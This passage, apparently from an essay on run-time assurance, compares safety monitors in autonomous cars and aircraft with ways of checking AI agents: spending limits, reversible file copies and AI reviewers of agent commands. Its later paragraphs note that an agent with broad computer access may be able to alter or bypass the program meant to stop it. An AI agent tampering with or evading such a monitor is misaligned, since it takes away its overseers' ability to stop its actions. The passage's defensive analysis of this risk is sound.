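They also don't measure the fallback on its own. Most of the benefit probably comes from ordinary driving, such as noticing a cyclist early or obeying a red light. To judge how well the cars reach safety when something fails, we would need to know how often they had to stop or pull over, where they stopped and how long they stayed there.

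### Tasks with no stopping distance

A car's monitor can calculate a stopping distance from a few measurements, and Auto GCAS can compare a predicted path with a map. An AI agent that reorganises a company's files has no comparable check. A deleted file may be recoverable if a copy exists and somebody notices in time, but a customer list sent to the wrong person cannot be taken back.

Something similar happens with physical robots when engineers consider more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time assurance has mostly dealt with immediate physical safety. A vehicle can avoid every obstacle and still accept a high-level command that leaves too little of its budget to finish the mission. The framework checks each command for such consequences, but engineers have to specify the checkpoints, forbidden areas and budget beforehand.

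They can do the same for parts of an agent's work. A spending limit is a reliable monitor, because a program only has to subtract the price from the remaining money and refuse the purchase if the result is negative. Working on a copy of the files makes most mistakes reversible. But a spending limit doesn't check whether the agent bought the right thing. That takes judgement, so companies use another AI model to review the agent's commands, and nobody has verified such a model the way engineers verify a braking controller.

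Run-time assurance also requires that the primary controller can't change or bypass the backup. A car's driving software doesn't normally modify the emergency braking system, but an agent with broad access to a computer may be able to change or avoid the program that is supposed to stop it. The monitor therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't alter.

A record like Waymo's is also much harder to build for agents that take on any task. Waymo's next million miles will probably resemble its last million, and its safety can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. An agent's next task may be completely different from its earlier ones, so a million safe programming tasks would be weak evidence that the same agent could run a payroll.
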